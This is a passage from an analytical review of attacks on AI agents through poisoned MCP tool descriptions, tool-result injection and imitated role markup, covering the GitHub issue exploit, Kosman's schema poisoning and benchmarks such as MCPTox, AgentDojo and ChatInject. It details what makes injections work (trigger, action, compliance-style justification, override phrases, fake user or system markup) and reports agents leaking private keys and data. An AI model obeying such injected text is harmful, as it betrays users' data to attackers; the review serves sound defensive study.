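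Unlike most poisoned descriptions, this one explicitly claims the highest priority, above all other tools and the user's requests. It also claims that priority for whatever the tool returns later. The compliance claim makes no sense, because its list of supposed legal duties includes gRPC, a technology that programs use to communicate. The post names no client or model, so it is weaker evidence of a working attack than the Cursor experiments. It is more useful on attackers' motives, arguing that taking over a computer is easy to detect and may yield little, whereas a server that stays installed could collect conversations for months.

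### Poison outside the description

In *Poison everywhere*, Simcha Kosman (2025), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, tested whether checking every tool description would be enough to catch these attacks. He altered the code that generates a tool's schema and moved the malicious instruction from the adder's description to other fields. He called this full-schema poisoning and tried four positions for the instruction in Cursor.

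| Where Kosman put the poison | Result in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The type of an argument, normally a word such as "string" | Failed: Cursor rejected the schema as invalid |
| The list of required arguments | Partial: the model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the call because it contained an unknown argument |
| An extra field that the tool's schema does not normally contain | Succeeded |
| The name of an argument | Succeeded |

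Ordinary software checks for malformed data stopped the two unsuccessful attempts. These checks could not recognise an attack, so a client with looser checks might have let both through.

The poisoned argument name is the hardest of these attacks to catch by filtering out suspicious language. The description was clean, and the schema contained no command, warning or appeal to authority. Kosman named the third argument after the contents of the user's private SSH key, and the model filled it in. This hardly counts as authority impersonation, except in the limited sense that a model normally learns what a tool needs from its list of arguments.

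Kosman then left all the metadata clean and put the attack in the tool's output. In his example, an agent calls a calculator and receives an error message with the false claim that the calculation requires the user's private key. The agent treats this as a mistake in its own call, reads the key with a file tool on another server, and calls the calculator again with the key. The calculator now returns the right answer. The attack exploits the protocol's recommendation to pass error messages to the model.

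In a second version, the attack comes from outside the tool. A weather tool with harmless code requests a forecast from an outside service that the attacker controls. If the request contains only a date, the service can return a false error and require the key as well. Once it receives the key, it returns a temperature. Inspecting the MCP server's description and code would reveal nothing wrong, and the outside service could behave properly throughout testing.

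These attacks are tool-result injections. Kosman called them "advanced" tool poisoning attacks, a name that obscures a practical difference. A client can review a tool description before the model sees it, but it has to handle a false error message in the middle of a task.

### An honest server and a stranger's text

In the calculator example, the attacker controlled the server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack without that control, using GitHub's official MCP server, which gives an agent access to the code repositories of a user's account. The demonstration account had a public repository, which contained a simple game, and several private ones with personal information. Anyone can open an issue (a publicly visible bug report or request) on a public repository.

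The attacker controlled only the text of one such issue. In the excerpt Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker praised the project, regretted that its author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to remedy this by going through the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter based on them. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the attacker also wrote that the author did not care about privacy. The author was the user, so the attacker had invented the user's consent.

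The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent found the planted issue, read the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the fictional user's plan to move to South America and a salary.

Claude Desktop asks users to confirm individual calls by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the sequence. Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gave no figure. Vetting the server would not have helped, because GitHub's code worked as intended.

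### The confused deputy

The GitHub user's agent was what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. For example, an office print service might be able to open every file on the network. If it checks only its own permissions, an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can get a copy by asking the service to print it.

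The attacker who wrote the GitHub issue could not read the private repositories, but the agent could, because the user had given it an access token. GitHub received a valid token and returned the files, so no access control failed. The same was true of the shadowed mail tool and the WhatsApp case, where the attacker had no access to the user's account but used it through the agent.

A conventional deputy can protect itself by checking the permissions of whoever made each request. An agent has trouble doing this because it cannot reliably tell who that was. The user's question and the stranger's issue reach the model in one sequence of tokens, and the tool call it writes does not record whose text prompted it.

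Willison made the connection on 9 April 2025, seven weeks before the GitHub case. He distinguished ordinary programming errors, such as a server passing unchecked text to the operating system's command line, from problems that better programming would not remove. He wrote that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", and he therefore identified two dangerous combinations. In the first, an agent has tools that act on the user's behalf and also reads untrusted text. In the second, it has private data, receives untrusted instructions and can send data out.

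He saw the same danger whenever a model with tools reads hostile text, whether or not it uses MCP. But MCP makes it easy to combine tools in dangerous ways, because users can add servers from many authors to one agent. He also asked what would happen if a stranger sent a WhatsApp message containing instructions. Invariant Labs added an experiment testing this to its own post the same day.

Willison considered rug pulls preventable, because a client can show each description and warn the user when it changes. He also wanted clients to require human approval, which the protocol only recommends, and to stop hiding scroll bars. He had no solution to the underlying problem of prompt injection, and pointed out that developers had known about it for more than two and a half years without finding a convincing remedy.

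Willison later called the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and applied the term to the GitHub case. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he advised users to avoid the combination themselves because vendors would not protect them. That advice is difficult to follow with GitHub's server, which supplies all three elements on its own. The trifecta also covers only data theft, not other kinds of harm. The false operating system manual from Trail of Bits damages the user's machine without sending data anywhere, so it falls under Willison's broader warning about tools that can act.

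### What one successful run establishes

The WhatsApp case was enough to show that a tool can cause harm even if the agent never calls it, and that a confirmation dialog may not show the user what is about to happen. Each demonstration establishes that the attacker's text could lead to the harmful action in one client, with one model, a particular set of tools and particular approval settings.

These demonstrations cannot establish how often an agent takes that path. None of the posts reports how many times the researchers ran an attack, and posts about failed attacks attract few readers. Some informative failures do appear, such as Kosman's two attempts that Cursor's checks stopped and the WhatsApp message that needed rewriting. Rewriting a text until it works is fairly realistic, since an attacker can also practise on a copy of the client. But it reveals little about how likely the finished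 text is to work against a different model. Estimating that requires experiments that count failures as well as successes.

Some claims in the posts go beyond what was tested. After an experiment with Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Invariant Labs wrote that the GitHub vulnerability affects any agent using the server, regardless of the underlying model. Any agent with those permissions is exposed to the stranger's text, but whether it obeys depends on the model and the client. Invariant Labs was also selling tools for scanning and controlling agents, which it advertised in its posts. This is a reason for caution about the broader claims, but it doesn't cast doubt on the published attacks, whose text other people could try.

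The first demonstrations also became outdated sooner for some clients than for others. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, published about a year after those demonstrations, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven clients. They found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop, which had followed the false operating system manual in April 2025, but Cursor remained highly susceptible to hidden arguments and to poisoning across tools. In the companion study, Huang and colleagues used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every client except Google's Gemini CLI, so the model cannot explain differences between the other six. The researchers conclude that the client matters more than the model, but their design can't support that comparison because it holds the model nearly constant.

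### Changes to the demonstrated products

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a form of rug pull in Cursor, which approved an MCP server by the name in its configuration file and ignored later changes to the command that starts it. Someone with write access to a shared project could get a harmless command approved and then replace it with one that gave them remote control of the victim's computer. The new command ran every time the victim opened the project, and the attack did not require deceiving a model. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025.

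The release notes did not mention the problem, but the three researchers, from the security company Check Point, tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new request for approval. This protects the command that starts the server, but not the descriptions that the server sends once it is running, which changed in the WhatsApp case.

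According to the software directory DEV.co, the `whatsapp-mcp` README includes a "lethal trifecta" warning. The warning may discourage some users from combining the server with others, but it does not prevent an attack on those who do.

GitHub made more extensive changes, although Invariant Labs had argued that changes to the server alone could not solve the problem. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server would scan the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets such as credentials. The server blocks any call that contains one, though the user can usually override the block. The scan would catch a leaked password but not a salary or a plan to move abroad, because those don't look like credentials.

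In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden material from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and text inside code blocks that a human reader would not see. This filter would have left the issue in the demonstration intact because it was ordinary visible prose. A more relevant change was an optional lockdown mode that, for public repositories, withholds issues, pull requests and comments written by people without push access, the right to change the repository's code. The stranger in the demonstration lacked push access, so the mode should block the planted issue when the agent tries to open it.

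On a public project, lockdown mode would presumably hide most bug reports submitted by users from the agent. DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter interesting but crude, because it would remove many useful contributions. The attack targets maintainers who want the agent's help with bug reports from users, and they have to leave lockdown mode off to get it.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found a further restriction in a small test. The tester tried to read two issues in a repository belonging to GitHub, one by an outsider and one by an author who should have had push access. The server refused both with the same error because the tester's access token did not let it check their authors' permissions. The test therefore showed that the mode blocks issues when it cannot check permissions, but not that it can distinguish a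 trusted author from an outsider.

The filter has also had flaws. The security company Aikido (2026) lists one, fixed in version 1.0.3, in which faulty checks could let malicious users bypass it. PT Security's *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes another, rated medium in severity, that affected versions up to 1.1.1 when several people shared one server. The server ran everyone's lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had logged in first, which made the server itself a confused deputy.

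## Experiments with poisoned tool descriptions

To estimate how often poisoned descriptions work, researchers have to test many of them on many models and count failures as well as successes. Wang, Gao and colleagues released *MCPTox* in August 2025 and later presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference. They describe it as the first benchmark for this purpose, a fixed set of test cases that others can run on new models. Shaikh and Montaruli followed in July 2026 with newer models and tools that actually ran.

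### The MCPTox benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their test cases from 45 public MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. Each case added an invented tool with a poisoned description to a server's tool list and included a harmless user request. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases from examples. The researchers then checked by hand that one of the server's own tools could carry out the malicious action, because the benchmark counts only damage done through a legitimate tool.

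The cases follow three patterns. In the first, the user asks for something the attacker's tool appears to offer, such as the current time, and the tool's description requires the agent to read a private key first. In the second, the attacker's tool is presented as a background security check that requires the agent to read the key before any file operation, so a request to create a file triggers the attack. In the third, parameter tampering, the agent calls the same tool it otherwise would, but with an altered argument, such as a different email recipient. The second and third are both forms of shadowing. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, although its counts for the three patterns (224, 548 and 725) add up to 1,497.

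Each model received a system prompt listing the server's real tools and the poisoned one, followed by the user's request. The researchers recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. They counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failure because they reasoned that it would be easier to notice.

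The mean success rate was 36.5% across 20 settings. Some models were tested twice, with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, closely followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Qwen3-14b with reasoning switched off had the lowest, 5.1%.

Parameter tampering succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to spot because the agent makes the call the user asked for and only one value in it is wrong. They report 26.7% for background checks and 36.7% for tools the user had asked for, though their results table averages about 31% for the latter.

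Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as though the malicious text were absent. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, so the attacker had influenced it, though not in the way the benchmark measures. A low attack success rate in this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model recognised the attack.

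### Trigger, action and justification

Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned description has three components. The trigger states when the agent should act, such as before any file operation. The action is the harmful step, such as reading the private key. The justification gives an innocent reason for the action, such as the system's need to verify the user's permissions. Claims of authority mostly appear in the justification, where the attacker invokes security, routing or compliance.

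To show that attacks through tool descriptions need instructions written for that purpose, the researchers took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places the attack in a tool's result, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and 0.0% without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for instructions written for tool descriptions.

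They offer two explanations. First, the borrowed texts contain only an action, so nothing prompts the model to carry it out. Second, a tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a description is one entry in a long list that the model received before the user's request.

Both explanations are plausible, but the test cannot distinguish between them. The borrowed texts lacked both a trigger and a justification, and nobody had tailored them to the server's tools. Removing only the trigger from a successful description would have been more informative. The result also comes from a single model.

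A payload may not always need a trigger or a justification. The simplest effective one that Shaikh and Montaruli describe is an order, marked as important, to read a credentials file and send it to an address, with no reason given. They report no separate success rate for it, but they list it among their working attacks, which suggests that the near-zero result for InjecAgent's texts does not extend to every bare command.

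### Twelve frameworks and a planted secret

Wang and colleagues recorded what a model proposed to do, while Shaikh and Montaruli let the agents carry out their actions. Each agent had access to the attacker's server and to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a small web server, which they called the canary, to stand in for the attacker's address and log every request it received.

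Between 22 and 24 July 2026, the researchers ran one harmless request through every combination of framework, model and attack scenario. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the poison was in the tool's main description, the only place that every framework exposes. Software searched the agents' calls for the canary's address or the secret and compared them with the canary's log. The researchers also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand. A second full run changed the overall success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts stayed the same.

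Errors ruled out 237 cells and the researchers skipped another 268, which leaves 9,215 valid ones. The 2,113 successes behind the overall rate of 22.9% divide as follows:

| What happened | Cells | Share of valid cells |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the canary | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the canary without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent addressed the canary in a call to one of the attacker's own tools | 1,067 | 11.6% |
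| The agent read the planted file but sent nothing | 290 | 3.1% |
| The agent used a tool that the scenario had forbidden | 14 | 0.2% |

The 2.8% figure understates what a real attacker could achieve. The attacker's tools in the experiment were dummies that logged each call and returned a stock answer, so they could not pass the secret to the canary. A real malicious server would receive whatever the agent put into the call. The researchers counted 1,067 such calls because they contained the canary's address, but some may not have contained the secret. If all of them had, the share of thefts would have been about 14%, still well below 22.9%.

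The experiment also had no control run with clean descriptions, so it is impossible to tell how often an agent would have opened the planted file anyway while looking around the folder.

### From 0.4% to 49.7%

The choice of model made far more difference than anything else in the experiment. These are some of the rates that Shaikh and Montaruli report:

| Model | Success rate of the attacks |
|---|---|
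| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid cells (about 42%), citing the poisoned description as the reason. A year earlier, no model in MCPTox had reached a 3% refusal rate. Amazon Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with no sign of detecting the attack.

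Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten cells, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. A host that relied on the model's commentary to detect attacks would have received a correct warning in those four cells, but the warning would not have prevented the call.

### What the frameworks contributed

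The success rates for nine of the 12 frameworks were between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the three exceptions to design decisions unrelated to poisoned descriptions.

Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time with Pydantic AI, which refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the attacker's server reused the name of an honest tool, so registration failed before the model saw anything. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the component that executes its calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The models still wrote the malicious calls, and the researchers warn against choosing AG2 for its security. The rate rose to 34.4% with smolagents, which has the model write Python code and presents tools as documented Python objects. The researchers suspect that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format, but they did not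 test that.

They also read the source code of the 11 frameworks other than OpenAI's direct interface and found where each one adds tool descriptions to the model's context unchecked. Some frameworks have features that look like protection against poisoned descriptions but address other problems. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it does not examine the description that prompted it. The smolagents sandbox limits the damage that code can do and has no effect on what the model reads. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's schema is well formed, but a well-formed schema can still contain malicious text.

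The audit supports the conclusion that no framework in the study deliberately defends against tool poisoning. The claim that frameworks hardly matter has weaker support. Across the nine similar frameworks, the gap between the highest and lowest rate for a single model had a median of 10.2 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. Differences in opposite directions cancel out when all the models are pooled. A developer who has already chosen a model could still gain or lose a good deal by changing frameworks.

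The researchers' own connecting code may also have hidden protection that some frameworks provide by accident. For five frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, they merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the attacker's version when two tools had the same name. They did this because the frameworks' standard adapters would have failed or dropped one of the tools. A failure would have stopped the attack, as it did in Pydantic AI.

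### Why the two overall rates are not comparable

It is tempting to read the fall from 36.5% in 2025 to 22.9% in 2026 as progress. The two experiments measured different things, however:

| | Wang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tools available | The real tools of one of 45 servers | Five tools for files and web requests |
| What the researchers recorded | The call the model proposed | Calls the agent sent, and requests that arrived |
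| Agent calls the attacker's own tool | Failure | Success, if the call contained the canary's address or the secret |
| Attacker's aim | Several kinds of harm, including redirected messages | Mainly theft of a planted secret |
| Attack texts | Written to fit each server's tools | The same 45 scenarios for every model |

Whether calls to the attacker's own tools count as successes could by itself change the result completely. Half of the successes in the 2026 experiment were such calls, which Wang and colleagues would not have counted. The later set of scenarios also includes techniques that almost never worked, which lowers the average. Shaikh and Montaruli propose comparing their highest rate for a single model, 49.7%, with the earlier maximum of 72.8%. This avoids averaging over different models but leaves the other differences in place.

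Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, the only model name that appears in both experiments, succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first and 3.6% in the second. The developer may have updated the model in between, but so large a drop could also mean that it was not using tools normally in 2026. Its rate did not vary across the nine similar frameworks, and neither did that of Gemma 3 27B, which also had a low rate. This pattern would be expected if the models seldom produced a working tool call in those frameworks. The researchers did not measure how well the models completed tasks without poison, so their data cannot show whether a model with a low rate was cautious or was failing to use its tools.

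### Which claims of authority work

Wang and colleagues reran their cases with a stock phrase in front of the malicious instruction and the rest of the description unchanged. The phrases added little to descriptions that already contained a plausible reason to follow the instruction. A tag marking the text as important raised the average success rate by 2.0 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 2.6 points for an order to ignore all previous instructions, but averages from their results table put that gain at between six and seven points.

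The averages combine large effects in opposite directions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag reduced the success rate of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the order to ignore previous instructions raised it to 53.7%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the tag raised the success rate of tools the user had asked for from 17.5% to 46.2%. An attacker who does not know the victim's model cannot be sure that an overt marker will help.

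Shaikh and Montaruli report a success rate of only 3.3% for the class they call authority spoofing. It would be a mistake to conclude that claims of authority rarely work. With 12 frameworks and 18 models, a single scenario can produce at most 216 cells, so the number of scenarios in each class can be worked out from its cell count:

| Attack class | Successes and valid cells | Success rate | Scenarios |
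|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 108 of 208 | 51.9% | 1 |
| Tool poisoning through the description | 1,460 of 5,359 | 27.2% | 26 |
| Confused deputy | 161 of 627 | 25.7% | 3 |
| Streaming injection | 47 of 209 | 22.5% | 1 |
| Memory poisoning | 118 of 1,025 | 11.5% | 5 |
| Notification injection | 21 of 209 | 10.0% | 1 |
| Dynamic registration | 8 of 209 | 3.8% | 1 |
| Authority spoofing (protocol) | 7 of 210 | 3.3% | 1 |
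| Unicode encoding (hidden characters) | 0 of 209 | 0.0% | 1 |

Eleven of the study's 14 classes, including five that the table leaves out, have only one scenario each. The rate for each of these classes therefore shows how 18 models responded to a single text. Running that text through 12 frameworks adds little information, since most of them pass it on unchanged. The authority spoofing text appears to be the one about protocol version negotiation, which is an obscure subject to claim authority over.

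Some of the other classes are claims of authority with technical names. In the streaming, notification and dynamic registration scenarios, the attacker's description mentions the mechanism, but the experiment never used it. The researchers acknowledge that they were testing whether models believe such statements. Success rates ranged from 3.8% to 22.5%, but each mechanism was tested with only one text, so the effect of the mechanism can't be separated from that of the wording.

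Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a mandatory compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of cells, the highest rate for any claim of authority. The class table doesn't show this result separately and evidently includes it under general tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that safety training is weaker in other languages than in English. That may be right, but they report no matching English version, so it is unclear how much the language and the compliance claim each contributed.

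The successful texts in the two experiments resemble each other. Shaikh and Montaruli report that their most effective payloads name a legitimate tool, specify where the data should go and give a reason. One asks for a file "for compliance logging". Such reasons, like the justifications in MCPTox, present the harmful step as routine procedure. Parameter binding, which concerns the arguments of a call, also had the highest rate in the class table, as parameter tampering did in the earlier benchmark. However, the newer figure comes from a single scenario.

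### Descriptions refined by software

People wrote the attacks in both experiments, relying on examples and experience, but an attacker can automate this work. In *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model rewrote a poisoned description, a second judged whether it looked malicious, and a third tested whether an agent would obey it. The results guided the next rewrite. The method requires no access to the victim's model or to the user's actual requests.

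In 548 MCPTox cases, all of the background-check type, the rewritten descriptions had a higher success rate than the handwritten originals in all 12 model settings, and by more than ten percentage points in eight of them. The rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4% with DeepSeek-V3, but barely changed with DeepSeek-R1, which already followed two thirds of the originals. The rewritten descriptions were also harder for automated detectors to recognise.

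The highest rate, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, is the least reliable of these figures. When Li and colleagues reran the original descriptions, they obtained 48.2% for this model, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of case. The two groups' baselines agree much better for most other models. Each setting was also evaluated only once. The search started from a text that already presented the extra step as a compliance requirement, so it refined that claim without comparing it with others.

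Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, used tool descriptions that contain no malicious instruction. Their attacker offers a tool that does the same job as a legitimate one and wants the agent to choose it. Any harm would come from the tool's code once the agent calls it. Software repeatedly rewrote each description, using an agent's choices as feedback and favouring natural language. The final descriptions read like mild advertising, with phrases such as "a reliable option".

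GPT-5 chose the attacker's tool in 92.13% of tests on one set of tasks, although the software had optimised the descriptions on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. The tests measured only whether the agent picked the tool, and the researchers built no malicious tools. An agent choosing at random between two equivalent tools would pick the attacker's about half the time. The stronger evidence comes from tests in which three honest tools could also do the job. The agent still chose the attacker's tool in 75.88% of those cases, compared with about a quarter expected by chance.

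The same experiment included comparison attacks that used claims of authority. With Llama-3.3-70B, adding a tag marked important to a copy of the honest description succeeded 48.22% of the time, and rewriting the description in an authoritative advertising style succeeded 43.26% of the time. Both rates are close to the 50% expected by chance. With GPT-5, the tag succeeded 42.55% of the time on the first set of tasks and 76.59% on the second. Three scanners detected the tag every time, whereas no detector flagged more than 6.36% of the optimised descriptions on either set.

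Twenty people ranked the descriptions by how suspicious they looked. On average, they ranked the tagged descriptions as the most suspicious and the optimised ones almost level with the honest ones. The sample is too small to prove that people cannot tell optimised descriptions from honest ones, but the result suggests that showing descriptions to users would offer little protection against this attack.

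### Poison that fades during a long task

The experiments described so far mostly test an agent's response to one request, often a single decision. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a poisoned description still works many steps into a task. The attacker disguised a tool as a translation utility, and its description directed the agent to use it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. The researchers ran 20-round tasks, varied the round in which the corrupted text appeared, and repeated each test 20 times.

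Qwen-2.5-7B never responded to the corrupted text, and the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B responded in some early rounds and then almost never. The researchers suspected that the models weren't connecting the corrupted text with a rule given much earlier. To test this, they inserted a few words about the corrupted text at the start of the model's reasoning. With those words added, Qwen-2.5-7B called the attacker's tool at least about 90% of the time in every round.

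An attacker cannot normally write into a model's reasoning, so the researchers used an optimisation program to find strings that lead the model to produce similar words itself. In one version, the string is in material that a legitimate tool retrieves, so the attacker must control both a server and some outside content. In the other, the string is in the tool description, and contradictory information in the retrieved material triggers it.

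Across seven multi-step tasks, the published rates for Qwen-2.5-7B correspond to 4 successes in 52 trials for the plain attack and 39 in 52 for the version with an optimised string in retrieved material. For Llama-3.1-8B, the plain attack succeeded in 38 of 52 trials, and the optimised string raised this to 47. Long tasks therefore make ordinary poisoned descriptions much less effective against some models than others. Zhou and colleagues report that strings optimised on these two small models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, an attack counted as a success if the model called the attacker's tool, without confirmation that anything was stolen.

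### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, because the same model can run with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the average attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points. In Li and colleagues' tests of their optimised descriptions, reasoning also raised the rate for Qwen3-32b, from 28.8% to 69.9%.

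The evidence on model size is less consistent. In MCPTox, the attack success rates for Qwen3 with reasoning on were 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly below-average rate, and the comparatively small Phi-4 was among the easiest models to attack.

The 2026 results show that capability alone does not determine vulnerability, since newer Claude models were less vulnerable than older ones while newer Mistral models were more so. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 21.6% for Mistral Large 2, 43.7% for its successor and 34.3% for the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

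A better explanation is that an attack succeeds only if the model is able to carry it out and does not refuse. To carry it out, the model must notice a rule in a long list of tools, remember it when the trigger occurs and make the extra call correctly. The many ignored attacks in MCPTox and the failure of Qwen-2.5-7B in long tasks suggest that weak models often fail at this. The frequent refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 show that a capable model can decline, but the results for Mistral Large 3 show that greater capability does not by itself lead to refusal.

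Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in alignment, the training that shapes a model's values and behaviour. They did not measure that investment, and they acknowledge that training on similar published attacks could also lower a model's rate.

A model that resists suspicious instructions may still be swayed by a description that contains none. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the attacker's description only praised the tool, and GPT-5 chose that tool about nine times out of ten. The tests did not include any Claude models, so it is unknown whether the models that resisted best in July would have chosen differently.

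## Experiments with tool results that pose as instructions

A tool result reaches the model right when it selects its next action, so an attacker who writes the result doesn't need the model to retain an instruction for later. But OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to treat instructions in tool results as information, which makes a bare command relatively weak there. The attacker can try to strengthen it by writing as the user, imitating the markup that separates roles, or claiming that the tool needs something before it can work. Experiments since 2024 have tested all three methods.

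### A message signed by the user

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that later researchers have often reused. It simulates an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The four environments contain 97 realistic user requests in total, and each has between five and nine attacker goals. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing every request with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

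The attacker can write only in places open to strangers, such as an email or a web page, and the agent sees the text when a tool returns it. After each run, ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent. The researchers chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that deceived the agent might also deceive the judge.

AgentDojo remains in use, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations. The same paper describes a check in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure to do so under injection is little evidence of resistance.

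Debenedetti and colleagues impersonated the user in their main attack, "Important message". The text addresses the model by name, claims to come from the user, who is also named, and tells the agent to complete another task before the original one. Against GPT-4o, it clearly outperformed an order to ignore previous instructions, a prompt from the older InjecAgent benchmark, and a plain to-do note. Choosing the best of these four texts for each test case raised the success rate by about another ten percentage points.

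The researchers then varied the names in the message:

| Names in the message | Success rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| "The model" and "the user" | 45.8% |
| User's correct name only | 46.1% |
| Model's correct name only | 44.8% |
| Both correct names | 47.7% |
| A wrong name for the user | 23.2% |
| A wrong name for the model | 23.7% |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by only 1.9 points. That gain may be due to chance, which can shift a rate measured over 629 cases by about four points in either direction. A wrong name cut the success rate in half. An attacker who doesn't know whose agent will read the text therefore does better to write "the user" than to guess a name.

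This comparison doesn't show how much the claim to be the user contributes, because the researchers did not test a version of the important message that removed only that claim. The version without names still makes it, and the other three texts differ from the important message in much more than their supposed sender.

Success also depended on the position of the injected text and on the task. Injections near the end of a tool's response succeeded up to 70% of the time. In the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, injections succeeded 92% of the time. In the travel environment, one of the attacker's goals was never achieved. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two.

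### Imitating the markup between roles

By September 2025, many newer models had become much harder to deceive with plain text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) reports an average success rate of 5.2% for plain-text attacks on six open models in three of AgentDojo's four environments. Changing the formatting but not the attacker's words raised the average to 32.1%.

Each chat model has its own template of role markers, such as OpenAI's harmony format, and the templates of open models are public. An attacker can therefore write a tool result that appears to contain a new system message followed by a new user message. The application still labels the whole text as a tool result, but a model that relies on the imitated markers will treat the attacker's command as the user's. Invariant Labs had used a similar trick in its WhatsApp message, which imitated the format of the tool's own output.

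Chang and colleagues compared four forms of attack. The simplest was a plain-text malicious instruction with an attention-grabbing opening. The second imitated system and user messages by putting the opening in system markup and the instruction in user markup. The other two used an invented seven-turn conversation, with and without markup, in which a user explains why an extra step is necessary and an assistant agrees to take it. The table gives the average success rates for the six open models.

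| Form of the attack | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction in imitated markup | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Invented conversation in imitated markup | 52.3% | 39.0% |

Comparing the same instruction with and without markup tests impersonation more cleanly than AgentDojo's variation of names, because only the markup changes. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain instruction but followed the version with markup 57.3% of the time. On AgentDojo, the rate for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained on the harmony format and its ranking of roles, rose from 0.3% to 51.4%.

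The invented conversation was less dependable. In plain text, it roughly quadrupled the average success rate on AgentDojo but halved the rate on InjecAgent. About half of the AgentDojo gain came from Qwen3. With markup, it was less effective than the simple instruction against Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 on AgentDojo.

Chang and colleagues also imitated the model's own reasoning by adding a brief statement of agreement inside fake reasoning markup. On AgentDojo, this raised the attack's success rate from 54.8% to 66.1% for Qwen3 and slightly lowered it for gpt-oss-120b. Imitating the start of a tool call had larger effects on some models, raising the rate for Kimi K2 from 29.3% to 44.2%. Imitating the model's own output can therefore help an attacker, but these texts already contained a fake user message, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that imitation alone.

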